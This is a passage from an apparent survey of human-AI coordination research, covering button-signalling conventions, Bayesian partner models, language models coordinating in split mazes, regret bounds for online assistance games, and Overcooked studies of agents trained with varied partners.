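Separate modules also help when the task changes and the partner doesn't, provided that people keep their conventions. To check this, Shih and colleagues had 23 pairs of people choose among four options from separate rooms. Both scored 1 if they chose the same good option. They had five tries at each of three problems, then moved on to three new ones. Pairs did much better on their first try at a new problem if they had already practised one with the same two good options than if the combination was new. They had evidently carried over a convention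 from the earlier problem, as David Lewis's account of precedent would predict.

The modular agents adapted faster than several alternatives in a choice game, a small version of Hanabi and a block-building task. The block-building task is very close to an assistance game. One player sees the target pattern and can move only the red block, while the other can move only the blue block and has to infer where it goes from the first player's moves. Most of the partners were programs, although one test used policies based on the choices of the people in the study.

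Their model treats a partner's choices in different situations as independent. A person who presses red for a strawberry is probably matching colours and will probably press yellow for a banana, but a robot using this model would not infer that. The assumption prevents the robot from generalizing wrongly when a code is arbitrary, but it slows learning with people, whose codes often follow a rule.

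### A convention that isn't on the list

The guarantee behind a Bayesian update depends on whether the list of types includes the partner's true type. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (2019) assumes in its experiments that it always does. Designers of robots for the public can't assume this, because nobody can list every code that a person might use.

Suppose the robot's list contains the two conventions, each with 10 percent slips, but the human swaps the meanings of the buttons every round. In the first round, the robot guesses, earns 0.5 on average, and becomes 90 percent sure of the convention she has just used. In the second round, she uses the other one, so the robot brings the wrong item and earns 0. The two observations cancel out, its belief returns to 1/2, and the cycle starts again. The robot averages 0.25 per round, which is less than the 0.5 it would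 earn without learning, by guessing at random every time, and less than the 0.6 it would earn with the tray.

If the list allowed no slips, the first round would rule out one convention and the second round the other. No type would be left, and the update would divide by zero. Allowing for slips avoids this error, but it also hides the fact that none of the types fits the human well. The posterior probabilities always add up to 1 and show only how well each type fits relative to the others, so the least bad type can still get a high probability.

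The robot could separately check whether the human fits any convention on its list. Over 20 rounds, a human who followed one of the two conventions would slip about twice, but this human departs from each of them ten times. A robot that kept count would have good reason to distrust its whole list and go back to the tray. Adding types that swap every round would solve this case, but the list would still miss a human who swaps every third round.

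Barrett and colleagues measure an agent's knowledge of its teammates on a scale that penalizes false confidence. Exact predictions score 1, treating all actions as equally likely scores 0, and predictions worse than that score below 0. A robot that is certain of red-for-A gets the lowest possible score, −1, with a red-for-B human. A robot that favors neither convention scores 0 and brings the tray.

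A longer list of types is less likely to leave someone out, but it can also slow learning, since more types will fit the first few observations. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) notes that when there are several partners, most methods treat their types as independent. That ignores useful information if a family shares a convention, because learning the mother's convention should change what the robot expects of her son.

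### Partners who can talk

Players who can talk could agree on a convention. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested whether language models do this. They gave two models copies of the same six-by-six maze. Each copy hid about half the squares, but together they showed the whole maze. The models had up to 50 turns to find a route and had to agree on every move, but could communicate in any way they liked. A run scored 1 if they reached the goal, and otherwise its score depended on how much of the way they had covered.

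Most of the 32 models could solve at least part of these mazes alone, and about half were nearly perfect when they could see the whole maze. To check whether split information caused the difficulty, the researchers also gave both copies to a single model. About a third of the models did significantly worse, but virtually all of them did worse still when they worked with another instance of themselves. Performance dropped most for smaller models distilled from larger ones.

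In one failure, two instances of Grok 3 used different coordinate conventions. The first gave coordinates as row and column without specifying the order, and the second read them as column and row. The first coordinates they exchanged were the start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), which are the same in either order and so couldn't reveal the mismatch. Either instance could have checked the order with the other, but neither had any indication that it needed to.

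The opening message had a large effect. OpenAI's o3 typically began by defining a coordinate system, describing its map and asking for the missing squares. GPT-4.1 mini explained the symbols but not how it would refer to positions. Together they averaged 0.77 when o3 went first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In the second case, o3 partly copied its partner's looser style and stopped trying to establish the whole map.

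Davidson and colleagues then had o3 write only the first message before a weaker model took over. This greatly improved the result, even though o3 had seen only half the maze and couldn't have given away the route. The later o3 joined a conversation between weaker models, the less it helped. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes. But a person using an assistant usually speaks first, and she is unlikely to begin by defining her terms. An assistant that copies her style, as o3 did with its weaker partner, may start work before either of them notices that they mean different things.

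## What happens when the human adapts too?

A robot that copies a person's convention after one failure does well as long as she keeps that convention. But she sees the failure too, and she may decide to copy the robot. Suppose each player in the repeated two-signal game starts with a random convention and reverses it after every failure. Half the time, their conventions match at the start and they succeed in every round. Otherwise, both players switch after each failure, so their conventions never match and they fail in every round. Averaged over many games, they earn 0.5 per round, less than the 0.6 from always bringing the tray.

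They do better if each reverses with probability 1/2 after a failure. They match in the next round if exactly one reverses, which happens half the time. Over T rounds they earn T − 1 + 1/2^T on average, which beats the tray if the game lasts at least two rounds. In a long game they average about one failure before they settle, compared with half a failure if the human keeps her convention and the robot copies it.

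### Who should change after a failure

In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Crawford and Haller (1990) studied this kind of problem in general. Their players have the same preferences but no shared labels for telling their options or roles apart. They can only randomize until the history of play distinguishes one option from another, after which they can use that history as a precedent.

A robot that knew how often the human reverses could choose the better response. The table shows the average number of failures in an endless game if both players keep their conventions after a success.

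| Human reverses after a failure | Robot always reverses | Robot reverses half the time | Robot never reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.5 | 1 | No limit |
| 20% of the time | 0.625 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 50% of the time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% of the time | 2.5 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Always | No limit | 1 | 0.5 |

A robot that chooses by tossing a coin fails once on average, whatever the human does. It can halve that average if it knows that she never changes what she does, but a robot that wrongly assumes this may keep failing forever.

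Unlike two interchangeable players, a person and a robot could use the difference between them to settle who adapts after a failure. The convention "the robot changes and the human stays" works perfectly, and so does the reverse. But the players can disagree about which convention to follow, just as they can disagree about the buttons.

With more than two items, the human learns more from a failure than the robot does. Suppose there are ten items and ten buttons, and she presses red and gets a pear. She now knows what red means to the robot, while the robot has learned only that she didn't want a pear. If she always uses the same code, the robot may need nine wrong deliveries to learn what a single button means. If the robot's code is fixed and gives each button a different item, she can learn all of it with at most nine failures.

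### Conventions that emerge from learning

Boutilier examined agents that learn from each other's choices through *fictitious play*. Each agent counts how often its partner has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as the partner's strategy, and plays a best response. Boutilier's left-right agents first choose at random. After a mismatch, both switch sides and miss again. Each has then seen left and right equally often, so both choose at random again. They can match only every other round, so the probability that they are still uncoordinated after k rounds, for even k, is 1/2^(k/2). They fail twice on average, compared with once for players who toss a coin after every failure.

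The agents escape repeated mismatches only because they choose randomly when two actions look equally good. Such ties become rarer if the two mismatches have different values. In one of Boutilier's examples, a match earns 4, one mismatch earns 1 and the other earns 0. At the start, each agent prefers the action that would earn 1 if they fail to match, so together they produce that mismatch. They can't randomize until the sixth round, and after that only every seventh round.

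Noise can also prevent ties. Suppose each agent ends up on the side it didn't choose 10 percent of the time, and sees where its partner arrived but not where it tried to go. Agents who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule are then almost, but not exactly, undecided after two mismatches, so they keep swapping sides until one of their actions fails. Boutilier found that agents with more reliable actions therefore took longer to coordinate. Letting them randomize among actions that were nearly as good as the best one helped somewhat.

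Agents that keep learning can also drift out of a convention after a run of bad luck. Boutilier wanted them to recognize when they had reached one and stop deliberating. In his method, agents discard any optimal joint action that is a less likely explanation of the latest outcome than another. If both agents end up on the left, both will go left from then on, even if both had been trying to go right. Each agent ignores what it privately knows about its own attempt, because otherwise the agents could settle on different conventions and never reconsider.

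In the two-signal game, the result of a guess shows both players which convention the human just used, so they could agree to keep using it. But this is another rule that both have to adopt, and a person who has never heard of it may instead use the convention that matches the robot's last delivery.

### Learning with a guarantee

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues specify how both players should learn and prove how well they will do. In their *online assistance game*, the repeated one-signal game described earlier, the sequence of wants θ_1, …, θ_T is fixed before play begins. The robot sees the reward r after each round t, but only the human can work out what another response would have earned, because only she knows θ_t.

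Their assistance regret can also be measured against a fraction α of what the best fixed joint policy would have earned:

R_α = α · max over (π_H, π_R) of Σ_t r(π_H, π_R; θ_t) − Σ_t r(π_H,t, π_R,t; θ_t)

Here π_H,t and π_R,t are the policies the players actually use in round t. If R_α grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

The proof separates the computational problem from the coordination problem. When the meta-player controls both policies, it only needs to search over robot policies, because the best human reply to each one is easy to find. A robot policy is a list of responses, one for each human action, and each new response adds less when the list already contains good ones. In the two-signal game, "tray on blue" adds 0.6 to an empty list but only 0.3 to a list that already contains "A on red". Functions with diminishing returns are *submodular*,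 and efficient algorithms can reach 1 − 1/e of their maximum.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless RP = NP. They translate a known hard problem, choosing k sets from a collection to cover as many elements as possible, into an assistance game. In the game, the elements are the human's possible wants, each set is a robot action that satisfies the wants in that set, and the human has k signals. Choosing the robot's response to each signal is then the same as choosing the k sets.

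For the coordination problem, the human plays her half of the pair that the meta-player's algorithm computes each round. The robot doesn't see the other half and has to learn a good response from its rewards. The central lemma bounds the result:

R_α ≤ R_central + R_track(S) + δT

R_central is the meta-player's α-regret. S is a limit on how often it switches to a new pair, and δ is the chance it exceeds that limit. R_track(S) is the robot's *tracking regret*, which measures how far the robot falls short of the best sequence of robot policies that changes no more often than the meta-player's does.

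The proof compares the players' actual reward with what the meta-player's policy pairs would have earned. The gap between the benchmark and the meta-player's reward is R_central. The remaining gap comes entirely from the robot, because the human plays the same policy in both cases. The meta-player's robot policy stays constant between switches, so a robot that tracks a slowly changing target well can't earn much less than that policy would. The last term covers the unlikely case of too many switches, in which the players could lose at most 1 per round.

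The lemma therefore implies that the human should change her policy rarely and the robot should adjust quickly when she does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues build a central algorithm that switches about √T times, ignoring logarithms and the size of the game. The robot runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action, so what it learns from a red press affects only its response to red. Its tracking regret grows like √(T · S) with S switches, so √T switches give an overall rate of T^(3/4).

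### A faster rate with a shared map

The players can reduce the regret to about √T if they share a map from sequences of human actions to robot policies. The human can then tell the robot about a switch instead of waiting for it to notice. She plays a prearranged random string of actions to announce the switch, then a second string that encodes the new robot policy. In a two-signal game of 1,000 rounds, the first string would take 20 presses, which is long enough that it has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing by accident during ordinary play. The second string would take four more. She can't use those 24 rounds to ask for what she wants, but afterwards the robot knows exactly how to respond.

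Halving the average shortfall per round takes 16 times as many rounds at the slower rate and four times as many at the faster rate. No algorithm can improve on √T in general, apart from logarithmic factors. But the players must fix the map and the opening string in advance as a convention, so they still need part of the briefing that the coordinator's solution required. Whether players can reach the faster rate without such a convention is an open question.

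The 63 percent guarantee is also weak in a small game. In the two-signal game, it ensures only about 0.63 per round in the long run, barely more than the tray yields. The lemma works with any central algorithm, and this game has only 36 joint policies, so the human could compare them all and aim for the full optimum.

The wants also have to be fixed in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an opponent who chose each want after seeing the earlier rounds could keep the players earning less than the best fixed pair of strategies, however long they play. Suppose there are three wants and two signals, and the right item earns a reward of 1. The players choose independently given the history, and each signal can lead to at most one item with a probability above one half. At least one want therefore succeeds no more than half the time, and the opponent picks it. In hindsight, the best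 fixed pair would have earned at least 2/3 per round, so the players lose at least 1/6 per round. What a person wants next often depends on what her robot has just brought her, even though she isn't trying to defeat it.

The largest remaining assumption is that the human runs the algorithm. She would have to record all her past wants, solve an optimization problem and sample from a complicated distribution, which nobody does by hand. An app could compute which button she should press, but she would have to enter what she wants, and the app could then send that directly to the robot.

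The robot's half of the argument requires weaker assumptions about the human. If her code changes only a few times, and not in response to the robot, a robot with low tracking regret will earn nearly as much as the best response to each version of her code. A person who reverses her code after every failure doesn't meet these conditions.

### Announcing the robot's policy

If the robot's policy comes from an optimal pair and the human knows that policy, her best response to it achieves the optimum. A designer could therefore try to make the planner's assumption true by telling her the policy. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, study a robot that tells the human its policy at the start of every episode and learns what she wants from how she responds.

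In their example, the two players control a cart in a grid of 49 cells whose doors are all locked. At each step, the robot can unlock two of the doors around the cart, and the human chooses which way to push the cart. Only the human knows where three rewards of different sizes are. By committing to a policy, the robot in effect builds a maze for her, and the route she takes reveals something about the rewards.

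How much the human's behaviour reveals about her reward function depends on the environment that the robot's policy creates. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the robot's policies can create any environment for an optimal human, her behaviour in one of them identifies the reward function, apart from its scale and a constant. In the two-signal game, the robot learns nothing from her press if it announces that it will always bring the tray, but learns what she wants if it announces "red for A, blue for B".

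The algorithm keeps track of the reward functions that could explain all the human's responses so far, picks one, and commits to the robot's policy from a pair of human and robot policies that is optimal for that reward function. In simulation, a robot that tried several policies cooperated much better after a few episodes than one that had observed only the response to its first policy. The simulated humans knew the robot's full policy and responded to it either optimally or with a known pattern of errors.

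Human errors make it harder to choose what to announce. If the human favours better actions but doesn't always pick the best one, there may be no policy that is best from every starting state. That rules out the usual method of computing a policy step by step, so Kleine Büning and colleagues use approximations. In simulation, these did better than ignoring the human's errors. In the two-signal game, the 60 percent threshold also applies to announced conventions.

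Most trained robots have a policy too complex to fit on a two-line label. The Minecraft assistant's policy is a neural network combined with a search, and a person would learn nothing useful from reading its parameters. A designer can announce a summary, such as "I copy your corrections", but the guarantee then holds only as far as the human can predict the robot's actions from that summary.

### Practice and legible actions

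People can also learn a policy by practising with it. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) proposed *cross-training*, in which a person and a robot repeatedly swap roles. As Kleine Büning and colleagues describe it, the person first does her part of the task while the robot observes her and updates its estimate of the reward. The robot then demonstrates what it has learned while she takes over its role.

In the two-signal game, the robot would first bring items in response to her presses. Then it would press a button for an item that both can see on a card, and she would fetch it. If the robot pressed blue for the strawberry, she would discover the mismatch before she needed anything from it. Swapping roles shows her the robot's code directly, so she doesn't have to infer it from the robot's mistakes. But the practice takes time and covers only the situations that come up.

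A third option is to make the robot's actions *legible*, so that a person watching can quickly tell what it is about to do. A robot that turns towards the strawberry and pauses before picking it up gives the person a chance to stop it. She still doesn't know the convention in advance, but a wrong guess does less harm, so guessing becomes worthwhile in shorter games. Legibility helps more when players act at the same time. If the robot clearly heads for the onions, the person can go for the plates without knowing anything about its policy.

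Legible actions can still fail if both players respond to them. Two people who meet in a corridor often see each other step aside and then both step back. They can read each other's movements, but they have no rule about who should give way.

### Pairs of people improve, but with whom?

Pairs of people get better when they play together repeatedly. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, had people play 20 episodes of a simplified Overcooked. After exclusions for inactivity, there were 18 pairs of people and 23 people who each played with an agent trained in self-play. The agent's policy was fixed, so only the person could adapt.

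The human pairs improved steadily. The people who played with the agent delivered a larger share of the dishes themselves over the episodes, rather than supplying onions, but their scores showed no significant change. A better partner could have raised the score, because two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 dishes per episode, far more than the agent and a person did.

McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the people working with the agent were probably learning too, but that their progress didn't show because the agent could do most of the task alone. The human pairs had to develop a shared strategy from nothing. Alternatively, people may have reorganized the work around the agent without finding a division of labour that suited it.

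A rising score could come from learning the controls, the recipe or the partner, and the data can't separate these explanations. An experimenter could tell them apart by giving each person a new partner halfway through. If the score dropped and then recovered, part of the improvement must have been specific to the first partner. McDonald and Gonzalez recruited the two groups separately and present the study as a demonstration of their software, not a definitive experiment.

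### Who pays for adapting

The way a machine learns can determine who ends up adjusting to whom. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, argue that earlier work, including a 2017 paper by Nikolaidis and colleagues, relied on untested assumptions about how people adapt to adaptive machines. In each of their three experiments, 20 people moved a mouse or a finger to make a bar on a screen as small as possible. The bar's height also depended on a hidden action by the machine, which was minimizing a different cost function.

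In the first experiment, the machine kept adjusting its action to lower its own cost. When it adjusted slowly, play settled near the Nash equilibrium. When it adjusted fast, it was in effect always responding to the person. Play then moved to the point that is best for her when she leads and the machine follows, which lowered her costs.

In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people responded to it and chose the best rule given that estimate. This also shifted the outcome in the person's favour. In the third, the machine tried slightly different rules for responding to the person and kept moving towards those that lowered its own cost, without having to infer what she wanted. It ended up close to its own ideal outcome at her expense, even though she was responding optimally to the rules she faced.

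In an assistance game, such a conflict can arise only if the designer left some burden on the human out of the reward. Suppose learning a new code for the buttons takes her effort worth 0.3, which the reward doesn't include. A robot that keeps its own code and waits for her to change then scores the same on the designer's measure as a robot that learns her code, since both average half a failure. But the robot that waits requires an additional 0.15 of effort from her on average.

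With ten items, the measure can favour the robot that doesn't adapt. The human learns more from each failure than the robot does, so the pair usually wastes fewer rounds if she does the learning. Training a robot only to maximize the shared reward, with simulated humans who adapt readily, would therefore tend to reward it for leaving the learning to her. Whether that is the right arrangement depends on how much effort it takes her and how often she has to repeat it. A family of four with one robot could agree on a single code and learn it once, but a nurse who works with a different robot on every ward would have to remember a code for each.

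## How do trained agents fare with people in Overcooked?

Much of the evidence on how trained agents work with people comes from one game, the simplified Overcooked that Carroll and colleagues built in 2019. Zhang, Liang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use it to study zero-shot coordination (*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, 2026). Two players control cooks in a small grid kitchen. At each time step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. Three onions in a pot turn into soup after 20 steps, and each delivery earns both players 20 points. Both players know the recipe and see the whole kitchen, so the difficulty is in coordinating their policies rather than in inferring a goal, as the robot must in an assistance game.

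The original experiments used five kitchens.

| Kitchen | Main difficulty | What the players need |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks share a tight space | Mostly to avoid collisions |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks travel around a narrow loop | To avoid collisions, which is easier if they agree on a direction |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs | A division of labour that suits their positions |
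| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone | A joint strategy, with no risk of collision |
| Counter Circuit | Carrying onions all the way round is slow | A less obvious joint strategy, passing onions over the counter |

### Agents that expect a partner like themselves

Carroll and colleagues tested three agents that learned or planned without human data. The first trained in self-play. The second came from population training, in which three agents trained with one another and an altered copy of the best regularly replaced the weakest. The third was a joint planner that worked much like the coordinator. It computed a near-optimal plan for both cooks, took the first step of its own half, saw what its partner did, and replanned from there.

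For comparison, the researchers trained an agent with a model of how people play. They recorded 12 to 17 games of people playing together in each kitchen, divided the games into two sets, and used behaviour cloning to train a human model on each set. The agent trained with one model, and the other served as the human proxy in the tests, so the agent had not played with it before.

Agents that trained only with a competent human model often learned little and let the model earn the points. An agent can score well this way because both players share the reward, whichever of them does the work. In most kitchens, the researchers therefore started training in self-play and gradually brought in the human model.

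The self-play and population-trained agents did extremely well when paired with agents trained the same way. With the human proxy, they struggled to match an agent that imitated people. To find out how much of this drop was avoidable, the researchers also trained an agent directly with the proxy. It scored lower than a pair of self-play agents, because the proxy plays worse than they do and no partner could fully make up for that. When playing with the proxy, the self-play agents scored far below this agent, while the agent trained with the other human model came much closer to it.

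### Why replanning did not rescue the joint planner

Planning was computationally feasible in only two of the kitchens, and the researchers tested the planner only with the proxy. Two joint planners together scored higher than two self-play agents, but the planner's score dropped drastically when it was paired with the proxy. Replanning after every step accounts for everyone's current position, but each new plan still assumes that the partner will carry out her half optimally. Carroll and colleagues noticed that much of the loss came from people moving much more slowly than the plan requires.

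Suppose the robot can finish a soup alone in 10 steps. With the human's help it would take 6, because the human needs 4 steps to bring the last onion and the robot needs 2 more to finish. The robot's planner therefore chooses to wait for the onion. But the human moves only once every three steps, so the onion takes 12 steps and the soup takes 14. The planner compares its options again at each step, always assuming that the human will move at every step from then on. It calculates that working alone would take 10 steps and waiting would take at most 6, so it keeps waiting. If the human never moved, the robot would wait for the whole game. A planner that treated the delay as evidence about the human's speed could switch to working alone.

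Giving the planner a human model solved the problem only when that model was the proxy's actual policy. With the other cloned model, the planner often got stuck in a loop with the proxy for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. Nothing broke the loops because the researchers had made all the players in this experiment deterministic to keep the search manageable. The agent that had learned by trial and error with the same cloned model coped much better with the model's errors.

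### The first test with people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each person played in all five kitchens with one of three agents, which had been trained by self-play, by population training or with the human model. The agent trained with the human model outscored the other two in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two kitchens. Overall, it scored higher than both by a statistically significant margin.

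The agent trained with the human model had a smaller advantage over the self-play agent when paired with people than when paired with the proxy, probably because people adapted to the agents and the proxy couldn't. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept to one route to the serving counter even when a person was standing in the way, and people learned to keep clear. In Coordination Ring, it usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. The agent trained with the human model took the shorter route when fetching soup, but tended to follow the person's choice of direction when carrying onions.

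The result also depends somewhat on which games are counted. The researchers removed 41 games, including many in which people seemed to be testing the agent or deliberately getting in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The cloned models were very poor in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the kitchens where a joint strategy matters most, and the researchers attribute the agent's weaker results there to this.

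The human model may have helped because of its randomness rather than its resemblance to people. Cloned models act more randomly than self-play agents, so an agent that trains with one encounters a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

### Many partners at several levels of skill

If variety is what helps, a designer might not need human data. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested this with a method called fictitious co-play. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in random seed, and saved each one at the start of training, when it earned half its final reward, and at the end, which gave them 96 partners. They then froze the partners and trained a new agent as a best response to the whole collection.

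The different seeds are meant to supply different conventions, and the earlier versions different levels of skill. In the repeated two-signal game, separate self-play runs would produce some partners with each convention, so an agent with memory would learn to guess in the first round and copy its partner's convention afterwards. Population training doesn't produce this variety in a game with a shared reward, because agents that train together have an incentive to settle on the same way of playing.

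Strouse and colleagues removed the earlier versions to see whether they mattered. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game across five kitchens, in a variant of Overcooked with tomato soup.

| Test partner | All 96 partners | Finished partners only | Finished partners with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
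| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The agent in the middle column had trained with 32 skilled partners from separate runs, so it had met whatever variety of conventions those runs produced. With the human proxy, it still delivered fewer than half as many soups as the agent trained with the full collection, which also included partners that played badly. Varying the size and memory of the skilled partners' networks helped, but less than including the bad players. Adding varied networks to the full collection didn't help further.

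In the study with people, 114 participants each played with agents from every training method and stated a preference after every two games. Fictitious co-play scored significantly higher than self-play, population training and an agent trained with a cloned human model. Participants also strongly preferred it to all three.

The comparison with the cloned model is less decisive than it looks, because the model learned from half of only five recorded games per kitchen, while Carroll and colleagues had roughly three times as many. The study shows that variety can beat a model built from very little human data, but not how a better human model would have done.

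### Partners who want something else

In fictitious co-play, every partner tries to maximize the game's score, even if it does so badly. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) designed a kitchen called Distant Tomato to show why this can fail. Players can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are further away, so onion soup is the better strategy. All the partners that fictitious co-play produced made only onion soup. An agent trained with them spoiled its partner's tomato soup by putting onions into the pot.

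The researchers' method, hidden-utility self-play, gives each training partner a private reward:

R_w(s, a₁, a₂) = Σ_k w_k · φ_k(s, a₁, a₂)

Here φ_k records whether a certain event has happened, such as someone picking up a tomato, and w_k is the bonus or penalty that the partner gets for it. The method works as follows:

1. Draw many sets of weights w at random.
2. For each set, train a partner to maximize its private reward, alongside an agent that maximizes the game's score.
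3. Discard partners that behave much like others, and add some ordinary partners that only want a high score.
4. Train the final agent to get a high score with all the partners that remain.

Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed human policy, there is a private reward that makes the policy part of an equilibrium. This guarantee is weak because a private reward that is always zero satisfies it. Every policy then gives the partner the same reward, so any policy is a best response. Whether the method prepares an agent for real people therefore depends on whether the listed events and random weights produce humanlike behaviour.

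The new agent showed the clearest benefit in the Distant Tomato kitchen, with a scripted partner that always put tomatoes in the pot. It averaged 277.9 points with this partner, while three agents trained with score-maximizing partners averaged between 15.6 and 23.3. The differences were much smaller with cloned human models in the original kitchens.

In the study with people, 60 volunteers each played in one of five kitchens. They first played freely with the agents and ranked them by helpfulness, then tried to score as high as possible. In the first stage, participants clearly preferred the new agent. In the second, it scored about the same as the other agents in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, and significantly higher in Counter Circuit, where it passed more onions over the counter. In a new kitchen called Many Orders, it averaged 383 points, while the others averaged between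 317 and 324. There, it used a middle pot much more than the other agents, which tended to ignore that pot.

In Distant Tomato, the new agent scored no higher than fictitious co-play with people who preferred onions (340 points against 344). But it was the only agent that ever correctly added tomatoes to a pot that already contained some. Yu and colleagues treat participants' opinions as more important than the score, because someone who prefers tomatoes may earn fewer points even with an ideal helper.

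In an assistance game, a person's preference for tomato soup would be part of θ, and the robot should try to make it. Hidden-utility self-play instead treats the preference as a bias and trains the agent to maximize the official score. The agent helps with tomatoes because completed tomato soups also earn points. If a person wanted to arrange plates on the counter, which earns nothing, the agent would learn to work around her.

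### Clashing partners and generated partners

Random seeds and random preferences may produce partners that differ in unimportant ways. Another method, CoMeDi, trains partners to do badly with one another so that they form incompatible conventions. It also includes a safeguard against partners that simply sabotage the game. In the user study from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), people averaged 3.25 playing Overcooked with an expert human partner. CoMeDi was the only agent that did better, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045).

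A finite list of partners can still leave gaps. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, therefore train a model that can generate new partners. Their method, GAMMA, uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress data and reconstruct it. The first network summarizes a recorded game as a short list of numbers z, which represents the player's style or skill. The second uses z and the game so far to predict the player's next action. For every practice game, the designer draws a new z and lets the second network play as the partner. The agent then maximizes its average reward over these partners:

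max over π of E_{z ~ p(z)} [ V(π, μ_z) ]

Here μ_z is the partner with style z, and V is the expected total reward. The model can be trained on human games, simulated games or both. A designer with only a few human games can see which values of z those games produce and draw more partners from that region.

In tests with people, GAMMA outperformed three methods that use simulated partners, including fictitious co-play and CoMeDi, even when it learned from the same partners. It also outperformed training with cloned human models. Liang and colleagues found human data highly effective, especially in a new and more complex kitchen. Strouse and colleagues had concluded otherwise from a much smaller set of recordings, so the value of human data seems to depend on how much there is and what kind of model learns from it.

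Blending styles makes more sense for some differences than for others. A partner halfway between a slow cook and a fast one is a cook of medium speed, but one halfway between the two conventions in the two-signal game may press the buttons at random, which is worse than either convention and unlike anyone who uses one. The generated partners cover more combinations of z, but they don't necessarily cover more of the ways people coordinate.

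### Learning from the last few games

An agent that has trained with many partners can adapt during a game if it has a memory. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) extends this adaptation across several games. It starts with 36 pairs of policies from hidden-utility self-play, each consisting of a partner with a preference and an agent that has learned a best response to that partner. It trains a transformer to predict what the best-response agent would do, given the current situation and a record of five games with the partner. At test time, the record starts empty and fills up as the new partner plays, while the network's weights do not change.

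Wang and colleagues tested CooT with unfamiliar simulated partners in five kitchens. CooT averaged 68.8 points, compared with 56.2 for hidden-utility self-play. Since both methods used partners from the same source, the difference probably comes from how the agent learned. CooT's scores rose over the first 15 games with a new partner. When the researchers switched the partner for one with a different preference, CooT took one to six games to recover. It did worse when it remembered more than five games, probably because older games were less informative about the partner's current behaviour.

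Thirty-six people then played Coordination Ring with CooT and three other agents, for eight consecutive rounds with each. Maximum entropy population training is a version of fictitious co-play that encourages the training partners to behave differently from one another. The imitation agent copied the same best-response agents as CooT but had no record of earlier play.

| Agent | Average score | Collaboration rating | Adaptivity rating | Participants who liked it best |
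|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
| Maximum entropy population | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Imitation | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

CooT came first on every measure, although the error ranges for its score and the runner-up's overlap. Among the agents below the top two, people earned 10 points more with the imitation agent than with hidden-utility self-play, but rated the imitation agent lower for both collaboration and adaptivity.

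Eight rounds with the same agent also give the person time to learn. Participants mentioned explicit adaptation by CooT nine times in their written comments, more often than for any other agent, but a rising score would not show which player had adapted. McDonald and Gonzalez's Overcooked data leave a similar question open.

In *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) aim for faster adaptation, within a single game. One part of their agent chooses among five or six skills based on how play develops, and another part carries out the chosen skill. During training, the agent receives a bonus when different skills lead to different actions. Without this bonus, all the skills can end up producing the same behaviour.

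A study that 24 people completed compared the new agent with HiPT, an earlier agent built from skills. The new agent scored higher in all five kitchens, from 60 points against HiPT's 46 in Coordination Ring to 198 against 136 in Asymmetric Advantages. The paper reports an improvement of 22 to 47 percent, but its averages imply 30 to 75 percent. No participant played with fictitious co-play or any of the other methods above, so the study doesn't show how the new agent compares with them.

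### Training in many kitchens

All the agents described so far trained in the same kitchen where they later played with people. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating, perhaps ones that people also use, in which case even self-play might work. Jha and colleagues tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) by training a single self-play agent in many automatically generated kitchens. Zhang and colleagues report that this agent coordinated better with people and also coped with kitchens it had never seen.

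Varying the environment can't remove every arbitrary convention. Zhang and colleagues show this in a simple game where two agents must go to the same goal out of two. The goals' positions vary, but a rule such as "go to the goal further left" always works, and another agent could learn to go right instead. Agents trained by self-play across environments handled new goal positions well, but their scores dropped when they were paired with agents from other training runs.

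Jha and colleagues had also tried to vary partners and environments together, without much success. Zhang and colleagues succeeded with a method they call Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). They train several self-play agents across many kitchens, save earlier versions of each, and then train a new agent with all of them, again across many kitchens. The new agent also has to predict how the kitchen will look after the next step. To do this well, it has to anticipate its partner's move as well as know the rules of the game. Without the prediction task, it scored clearly lower with other agents.

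In the goal game, only CECP did well when both the partner and the goal positions were new. Self-play across environments earned about half as much. In Overcooked, CECP earned a higher average score with cloned human models than any other method, even though it had never trained in the five original kitchens and most of the others had trained separately in each one.

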